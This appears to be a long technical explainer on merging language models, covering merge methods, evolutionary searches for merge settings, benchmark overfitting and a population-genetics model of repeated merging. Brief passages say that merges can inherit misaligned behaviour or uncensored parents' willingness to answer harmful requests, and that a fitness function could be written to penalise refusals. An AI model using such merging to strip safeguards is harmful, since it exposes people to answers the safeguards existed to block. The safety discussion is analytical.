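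Some developers don't merge their specialist models. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) says merging often gives disappointing results, and describes alternatives such as training one model on each field in turn or distilling all the specialists into a single student model.

The compromise is clearest in language skills, because whoever merges the models can choose each parent's weight. *BYOL* (2026) combined a general model with a specialist in Chichewa, a language of southern Africa. The merged model's Chichewa improved as the specialist's share grew, but its English peaked at a share of 30%, and the average for the two languages peaked at 60%. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) compared several merging methods on a range of languages. A simple weighted average did best in most cases but worst for Basque, the language with the least training data. The Welsh clinic would therefore have to test several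 methods and weights.

### Scoring higher than every parent

A merged model can have a higher average score than every parent without beating any specialist in its own field. The T-Tech model, for example, averages 76.3 across the five tests in the table, while the three specialists average 73.5, 74.0 and 74.4. But on four of the five tests, at least one specialist scores higher than the merged model. The merged model has the highest average because each specialist is weak outside its own field.

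Researchers call it constructive interference when a merged model scores higher than all of its parents. Hitit and colleagues looked for it in conditions closer to those of a hobbyist who downloads models from a public repository. They took four open-weight models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. For each model, they downloaded 12 fine-tuned versions from Hugging Face and merged subsets of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or all 12. They drew 15 random subsets of each size below 12 and used the same ones for every merging method. They then evaluated the merged models on 16 standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reasoning.

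Nobody had designed these fine-tuned versions to work together. The Qwen3 8B versions included a theorem prover, a finance model and two separately made uncensored models. Only 12 of the 48 versions scored higher than their base model on general tests.

The next table shows the average change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points. TSV-Merge, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting are recent methods that reshape the main patterns in each layer's weight changes.

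| Method | 2 parents | 4 parents | 8 parents | 12 parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | -0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | -4.52 | -2.55 | +0.43 | +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | -1.41 | -1.75 | -2.00 | -2.36 |
| Iso-C | -0.47 | -1.23 | -2.70 | -5.36 |

Only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model. It did so about half the time with two parents and every time with six or more, usually by less than one percentage point. These successes are not independent, though, because any two sets of ten models drawn from the same twelve share at least eight, and there is only one way to merge all twelve.

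The winning method was plain averaging, because Hitit and colleagues left the scaling factor $\lambda$ at 1 and used MergeKit's default setting, which divides the sum of the task vectors by the number of parents. With twelve parents, the average contains a twelfth of each parent's changes. The task vectors were nearly perpendicular, and the average of twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length has $1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 29%, of the length of each one.

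This kept the merged models close to the base. Varying $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1.9 made little difference, although accuracy dropped sharply at 10. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights several times farther from the base and lost accuracy. The small gain from averaging is therefore poor evidence that merging combined twelve sets of skills. The gain may come mostly from improvements that several parents shared, while their individual errors cancelled out.

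Hitit and colleagues also compared the merged models with the best fine-tuned version of each base model. They report that task arithmetic merges of four or more parents usually beat that version for three of the four base models. For Llama 3.1 8B, merges of that size never did.

The paper's figures for the best parent models are inconsistent. It gives the best Qwen3 4B version a score of 54.5%, below the base model's 55.3%, but also reports that three of the twelve versions beat the base model and nine beat the supposed best version. The reported gain of 1.72 points over the best parent must therefore be too high. The merged model beat the base by 0.88 points, so it beat the true best parent by less than that, if at all. The figures for the other three base models have the same problem, so the evidence for constructive interference is weaker than the evidence for an improvement over the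 base.

The tests are also a poor match for what the parents learned. All 16 are multiple-choice, and none requires writing a formal proof, writing a working program or holding a conversation. A merged model could lose the theorem prover's main skill and still raise the average score. The tests do not measure refusals either, so they cannot show whether merged models inherited the uncensored parents' tendency to answer harmful requests.

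### Why the two studies differ

Yadav and colleagues gave each specialist a separate task and tested the merged models on the same tasks. Hitit and colleagues merged models whose purposes overlapped or conflicted, then tested general ability. They argue that the conflicts between the parents explain why the more advanced methods did so badly.

One experiment merged three mathematical and three medical versions of Qwen3 at each of two sizes. With task arithmetic and TIES, the six-parent merge did about as well on medical questions as a merge of only the medical models, and about as well on mathematics as a merge of only the mathematical models. This is encouraging for combining clearly separate skills, including for clinical use. But the experiment compared merged models with one another, so it does not measure how far they fell short of the best single specialist.

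The choice of test may matter as much as the choice of parents. Five of the twelve Llama 3.2 3B versions were designed as specialists by MergeBench, a research project on merging, yet merges in this family gained no more than those in other families. The two studies broadly agree that a merge of many models tends to outperform the base model on tasks the parents were not specifically trained for. Yadav and colleagues found larger gains, but their models had up to eight times as many parameters.

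### Beating specialists in their own fields

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, set a higher standard. They compared each merged model with five specialists, each tested only in its own field: mathematics, science, code, instruction following or software tool use. For each of two Qwen3 models, training the specialists took about 5,000 GPU-hours, while merging them took minutes.

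For the smaller model, the merge averaged 63.7, compared with 63.9 for the specialists and 57.0 for the base. It was better at mathematics than the mathematics specialist, scoring 61.6% against 58.4% on the 2026 problems from AIME, a competition for American high-school students. Training on science also improved mathematics in this experiment, and the task vectors for the two fields were slightly aligned, so merging added some of that benefit. Training in the other fields did not improve instruction following in this way, and on one difficult test of it, the merged models kept only about 60% of the specialist's improvement.

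*Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) reports an even better result from giving five specialists extra training before merging them, so that they would disrupt one another less. The best merged models scored on average 2.9% above the specialists for Llama and 4.6% above them for Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google. These figures average the ratios of the merged model's score to each specialist's, so a large gain in one field can hide losses in others. Even so, they suggest that preparing specialists this way can remove the merge penalty on average.

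### Abilities that no parent had

A merged model may answer a question its parents got wrong without having gained a new ability, because language models choose their words partly at random and can fail a problem once and solve it on the next attempt. Wu and colleagues allowed for this by giving the smaller merged model and its base up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem. The merged model did clearly better on a single attempt, but with 32 attempts the base model solved about as many problems at least once. Merging made correct solutions more frequent, but there was no sign that it let the model solve problems the base model could not. The test covered only competition mathematics, and all the parents came from the same base.

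Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied abilities that arise during fine-tuning although nobody trained for them. One example was the activation oracle, a model that learns to answer questions about another model's internal activity. An oracle trained on two tasks together became good at auditing other models. Merging two oracles, each trained on one of the tasks, did not produce the same auditing ability at any weighting.

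Researchers found that merging preserves an unplanned trait when both parents have it. A merge of two broadly misaligned models, which behaved badly well beyond the narrow subject of their training, kept most of the bad behaviour. When only one parent had an unplanned trait, the trait usually faded faster than the skill that parent had been trained to perform.

Some evidence does suggest that a merged model can outperform both its parents. *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (2025) describes a question about a company's accounts that a merged model answered correctly after both its parents had failed. The finance model took a wrong figure from a table, and the mathematics model wrote about something unrelated. The merged model found both figures it needed and did the calculation. Two skills could plausibly combine like this in other cases, but this is one hand-picked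 question, and a model that misreads a table once may read it correctly on another attempt.

Multiple-choice tests cannot establish whether a merged model outperforms its parents. Random guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, and a slight shift in the probabilities a model assigns to the options can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The options also show the model what form an answer should take. A better test would set open-ended problems that require skills from both parents, such as writing medical notes in Welsh, and would give each parent many attempts. It should also test the parents together, with the medical model drafting a note and the Welsh model translating it. If the parents can already do the task this way, merging has only reduced the computing resources needed to combine their skills.

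## Evolutionary search for better merges

Anyone who merges models has to choose settings, such as how much weight each parent model gets and whether that weight should differ between layers. They could try a few settings by hand and keep the best result. An evolutionary search automates this by building hundreds of candidate merges, scoring each one, and using the best to generate the next batch.

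### Turning a merge into a search

*Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual search loop. The program starts with a population of random candidates, each a short list of merge settings. It builds the merged model for each list and measures the model's fitness, usually its accuracy on a set of questions. It then selects high-scoring lists as parents. Crossover mixes the settings of two parents, and mutation changes some settings at random. The program evaluates the new lists in the same way. After a fixed number of generations, it rebuilds the best model and tests it on questions not used in the search.

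Suppose each of the clinic's lists holds two numbers, the weight of the medical task vector and the weight of the Welsh one. The model built from (0.9, 0.3) answers 52% of a set of Welsh medical questions correctly, and the model built from (0.4, 0.8) answers 55%. Crossover can combine these lists into (0.9, 0.8), and mutation might lower the second number to 0.7. If the resulting model answers 61% correctly, its list replaces a lower-scoring one.

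The program needs only a score for each candidate, not a description of how the settings produce that score, so it can optimise almost anything measurable. The drawback is that every candidate has to be tested.

In the clinic's search, every list applies to the same two original models. Other searches keep a population of merged models and merge those with one another, so merging serves as crossover. Jiang (2024) proposed such a system in *EvoMerge*, with fine-tuning as the mutation.

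### A Japanese model that can do mathematics

The best-known early demonstration came from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They started with three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B: a general Japanese model (Shisa Gamma) and two English mathematics models (WizardMath and Abel).

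They merged the three models with DARE and TIES, and searched over the share of each parent's changes to keep and the weight to give them. The search tried 1,000 candidates using CMA-ES, an algorithm that samples settings from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the ones that scored well. Fitness was accuracy on 1,069 school mathematics problems translated into Japanese, and the final test used 250 different problems. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the model had written its reasoning in Japanese.

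| Model | Japanese mathematics, % correct |
|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (Japanese parent) | 9.6 |
| WizardMath (mathematics parent) | 18.4 |
| Abel (mathematics parent) | 30.0 |
| DARE and TIES merge with standard settings | 35.2 |
| Best parent after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 |
| Merge with searched weights | 52.0 |
| Merge with searched path through layers | 36.4 |
| Merge with both searches | 55.2 |

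The search made a large difference. Merging the same three parents by the same method with standard settings produced a model only slightly better than Abel. Fine-tuning on the problems the search used for scoring helped less than the search did.

The parents' low scores partly reflect the requirement to answer in Japanese. WizardMath solves 83.2% of similar problems in English, so it could do the mathematics but often failed to understand the Japanese or to answer in it. The merged model's 52.0% is strong evidence that merging combined the parents' skills, but weaker evidence that it created a new ability. Akiba and colleagues report that the merged models solved problems that none of the parents had solved, but each model had only one attempt, and correct reasoning in English counted as a failure.

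They also give an example in which translation alone doesn't explain the merged model's success. The problem required knowing that Setsubun, a Japanese festival, falls on the day before the traditional start of spring. The merged model solved it, while WizardMath failed even when given the question in English, though this is a single selected example.

The best weights added up to nearly two, so the search amplified the parents' changes instead of averaging them. It also kept a larger share of the Japanese model's changes than of the others'. That model's ancestor had trained on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) of Japanese, and DARE works poorly on models that differ so much from their base. The search apparently compensated for this weakness without any information about how the parents were made.

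The choice of parent models still mattered. When Akiba and colleagues added eight models unrelated to Japanese or mathematics, such as a biomedical model and an Arabic one, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 40.8% in a slightly modified version of the search.

### Searching for a path through the layers

The other search kept the weights fixed and changed the order in which text passes through the layers. For example, text might leave layer 10 of one model and enter layer 12 of another. With two 32-layer models, each step can use any of 64 layers or be skipped, so there are $65^{60}$, or about $10^{109}$, possible paths of 60 steps.

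Akiba and colleagues reduced this number by placing all 64 layers in a row and using three copies of that row. The search then selected which of the 192 positions to use. It also set the numbers that scale the signal between layers, which reduces the mismatch where layers from different models meet. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percent when the researchers removed this scaling from a finished model.

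Path search improved performance on Japanese mathematics much less than weight search did, and it enlarged the model from 7 billion to 10 billion parameters. Part of its benefit may come from removing harmful layers. In a similar experiment with larger models, the search skipped layer 30 of the mathematics parent. Deleting that layer from the original model raised its score from 8% to 10%, or five more correct answers out of 250.

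### M2N2: split points, competition and attraction

Akiba and colleagues had to decide in advance which groups of weights would share a setting. A later Sakana method, Model Merging of Natural Niches (M2N2), lets the boundaries evolve as well. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* describes how it keeps an archive of models and repeatedly merges two of them. Each merge picks a random split point $s$ in the list of weights and a random mixing ratio $w$:

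$$\theta_{\text{child}}=\big[\,f_w(\theta_A^{<s},\theta_B^{<s}),\; f_{1-w}(\theta_A^{\ge s},\theta_B^{\ge s})\,\big]$$

Here $f_w$ is a SLERP merge that gives model B the share $w$. If $w$ is 0.2, the child is mostly A before the split point and mostly B after it. The child enters the archive if it scores higher than the worst model there. Since children can become parents, their descendants can accumulate many split points that no engineer chose.

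An archive that simply kept the highest scorers would soon fill with similar models. M2N2 prevents this by limiting how much fitness the archive can earn from each question. For questions that a model gets either right or wrong, the fitness of model $i$ is essentially

$$F_i=\sum_j\frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_k s_{kj}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If ten models answer a question correctly, each earns a tenth of a point. A model that is the only one to answer it earns the full point, so a model with a rare skill can stay in the archive despite a mediocre average.

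M2N2 also chooses pairs with complementary strengths, which the paper calls attraction. It picks the first parent by fitness. It then favours a second parent that succeeds where the first fails, with extra credit for questions that few other models can answer:

$$g(A,B)=\sum_j\frac{\max(s_{Bj}-s_{Aj},\,0)}{\sum_k s_{kj}}$$

A Welsh medical model would therefore tend to pair with a model that answers the medical questions it gets wrong, even if another model has a higher total score.

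The main language-model test merged a version of WizardMath with AgentEvol, a model trained to act in simulated environments such as an online shop. The table gives averages over three runs. Every search method was allowed 1,000 evaluations.

| Model or method | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
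| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Plain genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| CMA-ES with one weight per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

Split points raised the average by 2.3 points. Attraction raised it by less than half a point, which is smaller than the variation between runs, so this test doesn't establish that attraction helps language models. Attraction did help in a smaller experiment that merged pretrained image classifiers.

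M2N2 kept nearly all the shopping skill but lost almost half the mathematics score. A router that sent each task to the right parent would average 81.6. M2N2 searches better than the alternatives in the table, but a good search can still leave a large merge penalty.

The paper also reports the first use of merging to evolve models from scratch. The researchers started with randomly initialised networks and evolved them to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. M2N2 clearly beat the other merging methods and did about as well as CMA-ES, which adjusted the weights directly. Ten runs of M2N2 took about an hour, compared with 15 hours for CMA-ES.

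These networks had only 19,210 parameters, and the search mutated their weights by adding random noise. The noise kept supplying new variation, so merging alone did not create the ability to read digits. The researchers left mutation out of their language-model experiments because random changes don't work well on large models. The digit result therefore gives little reason to expect that merging could build a language model from random weights.

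### Bringing the search to a home computer

The language-model experiment took about a day per method on four H100s, which are expensive data-centre processors. Most of the computation goes into testing candidates. In *MERGE³*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimate that Akiba and colleagues' search over weights would take more than a month on a single RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card.

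MERGE³ reduces the amount of testing by about fiftyfold. It gives each candidate a small random sample of the questions, about 2% of them in the Japanese mathematics experiment, and estimates how the model would do on the rest. The estimate uses item response theory, a statistical method from school and university testing. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\gamma-b)}}$$

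where $\gamma$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how strongly the question depends on that ability. The real method uses several abilities at once. It learns the questions' properties from public test results and measures the parents' abilities by giving them the full test once.

Mencattini and colleagues then assume that a merged model's ability is a weighted sum of its parents' abilities. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and the parents' abilities are 2 and 0. The parents have a 73% and a 27% chance of answering correctly, and an equal mixture, with an ability of 1, has a 50% chance. The program finds the mixture that best fits the candidate's answers to the sampled questions, then combines those answers with predictions for the unseen questions.

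The assumption can't always hold, because merging sometimes damages both parents' skills. Mencattini and colleagues argue that it is adequate for the merges they want to find, which are those that improve on the parents. Their estimates were more accurate than those of standard methods, but the lower-compute search still found a worse Japanese mathematics model than the full search did.

Evolutionary search also worked in other languages. Merging a mathematics model with language-specific models raised accuracy on translated problems by 10 to 20 percent over both parents. To check that the gains didn't come just from fitting the small sample used in the search, the researchers merged an Italian model with itself and found no improvement. They also merged Italian, English, German and Dutch models. The merged model beat each parent on a science test in that parent's language, with the largest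 gain in Dutch, from 50% to 69%.

Mergenetic, a software library from the same group, combines 19 evolutionary algorithms with six merging methods and has a graphical interface for people who don't write code. It needs a graphics card at about the level of an RTX 2080, which is common in gaming computers but beyond most laptops. Song and Zheng describe another way to save computation, Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings. It can match evolutionary search with far fewer tests when the settings are simple mixing weights.

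### Diagnostics and pruning in 2026

The South Korean company VIDRAFT added a diagnostic to help guide the search. In *Darwin Family*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) run 123 sample prompts through both parents and compare how each layer responds to reasoning tasks and to everyday conversation. This comparison, together with statistics about the weights, suggests how much of each parent to use in each part of the merged model. Each candidate has 14 settings, one of which determines how much to rely on the diagnostic.

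VIDRAFT's main model, Darwin-27B-Opus, merges Qwen3.5-27B with a version of that model trained on reasoning examples from Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 85.5% and 86.2% for its parents and 86.1% for a simple average. VIDRAFT ran the comparisons with the parents itself. On April 22, 2026, the model ranked sixth of 1,252 on the test's public leaderboard.

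GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the merged model's lead over its better parent is between one and two questions. Kim and colleagues averaged 30 runs, which reduces noise from random word choice but not the uncertainty from the small number of questions. The search also selected its final candidates by their scores on reasoning benchmarks, which can inflate the winner's score on the same questions. The merged model beat both parents on eight of nine tests. The exception was MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where it scored 77.6% and the better parent scored 78.2%.

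With the diagnostic switched off, the score fell to 84.4%, below both parents. That comparison is unfair to ordinary evolutionary search, because Kim and colleagues kept the other 13 settings, which the search had tuned to work with the diagnostic. A proper baseline would repeat the search without the diagnostic.

The evolved settings suggest a pattern worth testing. In three models of different sizes, the search took most of the attention layers, which move information between words, from the general parent. It took most of the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, from the specialist.

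*Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the M2N2 approach by using pruning as mutation. The program sets a model's smallest weights to zero, and a merge can then fill the gaps with the other parent's weights. The fitness score also rewards models with more zeros. Pruning is meant to remove weights that would otherwise interfere with the other parent's skills.

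Zhang and colleagues tested this on a mathematics model and a multilingual model, each with 3 billion parameters. The best of several versions scored an average of 48.4% on two tests, and the default settings scored 47.5%. Particle swarm optimisation, a rival search method, scored 47.2%, and plain averaging scored 46.4%. On the multilingual test, plain averaging did better than the best version, scoring 18.5% to its 17.0%. The comparison leaves out the two parent models and M2N2, so it doesn't show whether pruning improves on either.

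### Overfitting to the score

A search that tries a thousand candidates will find some that do well on its questions by luck. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide unusually clear evidence of this in *EvoGM* because they publish scores on both the search questions and new ones. Their method trains a small neural network to propose better weights from the results of earlier attempts. They merged ten specialists made from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and ran a separate search for each of eight tests. The table shows the percentage-point gain over the base model on five of these tests.

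| Test | Gain on search questions | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Graph problems (NLGraph) | 26.0 | 25.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 24.0 | 27.9 |
| Difficult academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 15.8 | 1.7 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 7.0 | 1.3 |

The gains in graph problems and mathematics were real, but most of the gain on the other three tests disappeared. A user could not have told from the search scores alone which gains were real.

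Jiang and colleagues also searched for a single model that would do well on all eight tests. Their published average includes the questions used in the search. On the questions not used in the search, the model averages 35.5%, compared with 34.7% for task arithmetic without an evolutionary search and 37.3% for using the best specialist on each test. The search therefore gained less than one percentage point over a merge that needs much less compute.

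Public rankings can also cause overfitting across many users' merges. Akiba and colleagues describe Automerger, an experiment that repeatedly merged two random models from the top 20 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Successful merges could join the leaderboard and become parents of later merges. Akiba and colleagues predicted that this process would overfit models to the leaderboard's tests, even though no single merge involved much searching.

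### Why a fixed pool runs out of variety

Repeated merging also makes models more alike. If every child is the plain average of two parents drawn at random, the variance of each weight across the population halves every generation. After ten generations, about a thousandth of the original variance remains. Selection speeds up this loss when a few successful models produce most of the children.

In the M2N2 experiments, the plain genetic algorithm's whole archive collapsed onto essentially one solution. In the digit experiment, crossover helped the genetic algorithm at first but made it converge sooner on a worse result. Larger archives and stronger competition for questions delayed convergence but slowed early progress.

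In the EvoGM experiments, rival search methods stopped improving after about five rounds. Jiang and colleagues responded by replacing the original specialists with the best merged models and restarting the search from those, which led to further gains. Restarting changes which merges are tried but adds nothing the original models lacked, because the replacements and any later merges of them are still weighted sums of the original task vectors.

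M2N2's split points allow more combinations, but without mutation they too only rearrange what the seed models contain. Jiang's EvoMerge fine-tuned its models between merges, but always on the same dataset. In its last experiment, six generations raised the average score from the best starting model's 75.28 to 75.29. A population may need to learn new skills between merges to keep improving.

### What the score leaves out

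Evolutionary search does not select for abilities that don't affect fitness. The search that produced the Japanese mathematics merge scored only mathematics, so it could not detect losses in other abilities. The merge averaged 70.5 across nine language tasks, up from its Japanese parent's 66.1, but its score on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another fell from 72.1 to 65.7.

Merged models can also keep abilities that the search doesn't score. The M2N2 researchers merged four image generators and scored the merged models using only Japanese captions, but the result still followed English prompts well. This was probably helped by the fact that three of the four parents were trained mainly on English. A skill that only one parent has would be more likely to be lost.

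The same applies to safeguards. Suppose two of the clinic's candidates answer the same number of Welsh medical questions correctly, but only one refuses to explain how to poison someone. The search rates them as equal and may keep either. If the safer candidate also refuses some legitimate questions about drug doses, it loses points, and the search could favour the less safe one.

Akiba and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not cover alignment, and Jiang and colleagues warn that merged models may inherit unsafe behaviour. The EvoGM experiments include two tests labelled as safety-related, but these measure truthfulness and whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

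Mergenetic lets users write their own fitness functions and optimise several goals at once, so a search can score candidates on refusing harmful requests as well as on accuracy. If the two scores were simply added together, a large gain in medical accuracy could outweigh a loss of safeguards. A stricter search would discard any candidate that gives harmful responses more often than its safest parent, then test the winner on harmful requests not used in the search. Someone who wanted an uncensored model could use the same software to penalise refusals.

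## Repeated merging as inheritance: a population-genetic model and its tests

An evolutionary search that starts from a fixed pool of models can only rearrange what those models contain. People keep fine-tuning public models between merges, however. In September 2026, Gilestro asked what happens to skills over many generations of training and merging. He based his predictions on population genetics, the mathematics of how traits spread and disappear in breeding populations.

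Gilestro, the sole author, derives some results mathematically, gets others from simulations of an idealised population, and measures the rest in trained networks, including language models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The derivations and simulations show what follows from certain assumptions, but only the measurements can show whether real models behave that way. The AI models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the text under his direction.

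### Inheritance from one parent

The mathematical model begins with asexual reproduction, in which each AI model learns from the output of a single parent. It represents an AI model's knowledge as a list of items, such as facts or skills, each with some probability of appearing in a random sample of that model's output. The child's probabilities are the frequencies observed in $n$ samples from its parent, so an item absent from all the samples is lost.

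Biologists call this kind of chance loss genetic drift, and the procedure is identical to their standard description of it, the Wright-Fisher model. One measure of diversity is the probability $H$ that two random samples are different items. Drift reduces it at a known rate:

$$H=1-\sum_i p_i^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[H_t]=H_0\left(1-\tfrac1n\right)^t$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of item $i$ and $t$ counts generations. With 200 samples per generation, half the diversity is lost in about 138 generations, and rare items tend to disappear first. Gilestro's simulation matched the formula to within 0.5%. Since the simulation shares the formula's assumptions, the match confirms that the code works but does not show whether the formula holds for trained models.

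Real data can offset drift, much as immigrants keep a small population varied. Gilestro derives that if each generation also learns from $m$ real examples, a small minority of its training data, diversity settles at about $2m/(2m+1)$ of the diversity in the real data. One real example per generation preserves two thirds of it and ten preserve 95%, however many examples come from the parent. Protecting a particular rare skill takes far more real examples. If the skill appears in one real example in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 has only a 63% chance of including it.

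Trained networks roughly followed the theory. In one experiment, each new image generator was trained only on digit images from its predecessor. The first could produce thirty kinds of digit, but after fifteen generations only one kind was left. Adding about 10% real digits to the training data preserved all thirty. Some other networks lost variety more slowly than the theory predicts, because they assigned a little probability to items missing from their training data.

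### Blending inheritance

With two or more parents, the outcome depends on how their contributions combine. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out a problem for Darwin's theory. If offspring are an average of their parents, a rare useful trait loses half its strength each time its carrier mates with an ordinary partner. After ten generations less than a thousandth would remain, so natural selection could never establish the trait. Biologists abandoned this view of heredity, known as blending inheritance, once they accepted Mendel's finding that parents pass on traits as discrete units.

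Jenkin's problem also occurs when weights are averaged. If one of $N$ parents has a change $\tau$ that the others lack, the average contains only $\tau/N$. The clinic's first merge keeps half of the Welsh task vector. Merging the result with a model that lacks that vector leaves a quarter, and another such merge leaves an eighth.

Gilestro proves a related result for a child trained on the average of its parents' outputs. A rare item is no more likely to survive than if the child were trained on one parent picked at random. Suppose a fact appears in one in 10,000 outputs from one of three parents and never in outputs from the other two, and the child is trained on 100 outputs. With a random parent, the child has a one-in-three chance of getting the parent that produces the fact and then about a 1% chance of seeing it, or about 0.33% overall. With the average of all three, the fact is always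 in the mixture but a third as common, so the chance is again about 0.33%.

Averaging is more likely to pass on common items. If the fact made up 5% of the outputs of the parent that has it, it would reach the child 33% of the time with a random parent and 81% of the time with the average.

The proof doesn't cover merging itself, because a network's outputs are not proportional to its weights. Gilestro applies it to weight averaging only as an analogy. A skill may also survive when its task vector is half as long. The dilution to $1/N$ comes from dividing by the number of parents. Task arithmetic can instead add every change at full strength, though larger changes are more likely to interfere with one another.

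### The Fisher-Muller effect

Biologists have a name for the advantage of bringing together useful mutations from separate lineages: the Fisher-Muller effect, after the geneticists Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller. The more the parents differ, the more there is to bring together. Suppose each of $N$ parents holds a given rare item with probability $q$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between what the parents hold. The expected share of rare items that at least one parent holds is

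$$\rho q+(1-\rho)\big(1-(1-q)^N\big)$$

If three parents each hold 30% of the rare items independently, together they hold about 66%. If their holdings have a correlation of 0.5, together they hold about 48%. In Gilestro's simulation, a child that took each item from the parent with the strongest version kept more items with each added parent. This requires knowing which parent is strongest on each item. Routing is the nearest practical equivalent, because it keeps every specialist intact.

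Gilestro tested which kind of inheritance merging resembles in language models by training three LoRA adapters on the same Qwen2.5 base, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. On easy versions of the tasks, merging produced the Fisher-Muller effect. At 0.5 billion parameters, the merged model scored 0.65 across all three tasks and the best specialist scored 0.59, averaged over five training runs. At 7 billion parameters, the scores were 0.87 and 0.81 over three runs. With SmolLM2, an unrelated base model, they were 0.66 and 0.61. At the smallest size, the merged model's lead was statistically clear for TIES but not for plain averaging, which beat the best specialist in four of five runs.

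These leads, like the T-Tech model's, come from breadth, because only the merged models were competent at all three tasks. Routing still beat averaging at 0.5 billion parameters, so merging did not surpass what the specialists could do together.

On harder versions of the tasks, the averaged model's advantage over the best specialist disappeared. At 7 billion parameters, both scored 0.41, while routing scored 0.50. With SmolLM2, routing scored 0.33 and averaging scored 0.17, below the best specialist. Gilestro concludes that averaging does little harm when the base model can nearly do the tasks already, and more when success depends on what the specialists learned. *Will it Merge?* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuned knowledge survives merging better if the base model already had some knowledge relevant to the question.

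On the hard tasks, testing several mixtures and keeping the best one beat a mixture fixed in advance in every run, including one in which the fixed mixture failed badly. Untested merges should be riskier when skills depend on one another, because a merge can break up a combination that worked. Gilestro reproduced this effect only in simulation and lists it as an untested hypothesis for language models.

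### Six generations of merging

The longest experiment followed three lineages that began with the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In each generation, every lineage trained its adapter on a new task from a public dataset, such as answering science questions. The training data contained 300 examples of the new task, plus 150 from earlier tasks to prevent forgetting. The policy under test then determined whether the lineages merged. Each lineage trained on the same six tasks in a different order, so merging could add new skills to a lineage at first but not by the end.

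The table gives the final accuracy over all six tasks, averaged over three training runs. For comparison, a single model that learned all six tasks without merging reached 0.80.

| Merging policy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 0.792 |
| Merge in the early generations, then stop | 0.793 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor | 0.66 |
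| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |
| Always merge, with self-generated examples of earlier tasks | 0.31 |

Compulsory merging kept pace with never merging for three generations, then accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27. The lineages lost old skills as well as failing to pick up new ones, and their accuracy on tasks they had already learned dropped to 0.24. The policy was also severe, because the program had to take 30%, 50% or 70% of the adapter from the partner even when every option did harm.

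Lineages that could choose whether to merge led at the start, by 0.68 to 0.60, but those that never merged caught up. By the sixth generation, the lineages with a choice rejected every merge. Merging therefore sped up early learning without raising the final level, which is unsurprising because every lineage was eventually trained on every task. Gilestro expected competition to make the early lead last, so he ran a version in which a copy of the best lineage replaced the worst after each generation. Even then, the lineages that never merged finished slightly ahead, by 0.804 to 0.793.

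A separate simulation followed 60 artificial genomes for 80 generations to examine what selection rewards. Without recombination, or without protection for unusual variants, the population settled on a poor solution. When the score rewarded agreement with the rest of the population instead of correct answers, the population became uniform and wrong. This result follows directly from the scoring rule, but it illustrates the danger of letting models grade one another with no outside check.

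Merging with an ancestor combines a lineage's current adapter with one saved three generations earlier. The older adapter lacks the lineage's three newest skills but answers questions in the same ways. This resembles a seed bank, where old seeds sprout and breed with later plants. Gilestro counts this policy as a way to avoid collapse, and it beat merging with another lineage in every run, but it finished about 14 percentage points below never merging.

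Gilestro's first explanation for these results was that merging stops helping once partners have no new skills to add. This seemed to fit the data, since the share of optional merges that the lineages rejected rose from 44% to 100% as new skills ran out. To test it, he rearranged the tasks so that partners had no new skills to add at first, the most in the third generation and none again at the end. The rejection rate still rose, from 44% to 89%. After he adjusted for generation number, it showed no relation to the new skills a partner could add.

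Another possible cause was conflict between answer formats. One task required "yes" or "no", while another required "1" or "2" for a similar two-way choice. In two more experiments, the lineages learned this pair of tasks either in the first two generations or in the last two. Compulsory merging collapsed both times, ending at 0.28 and 0.39. When the pair came last, the collapse began in generation four, before either task had been introduced.

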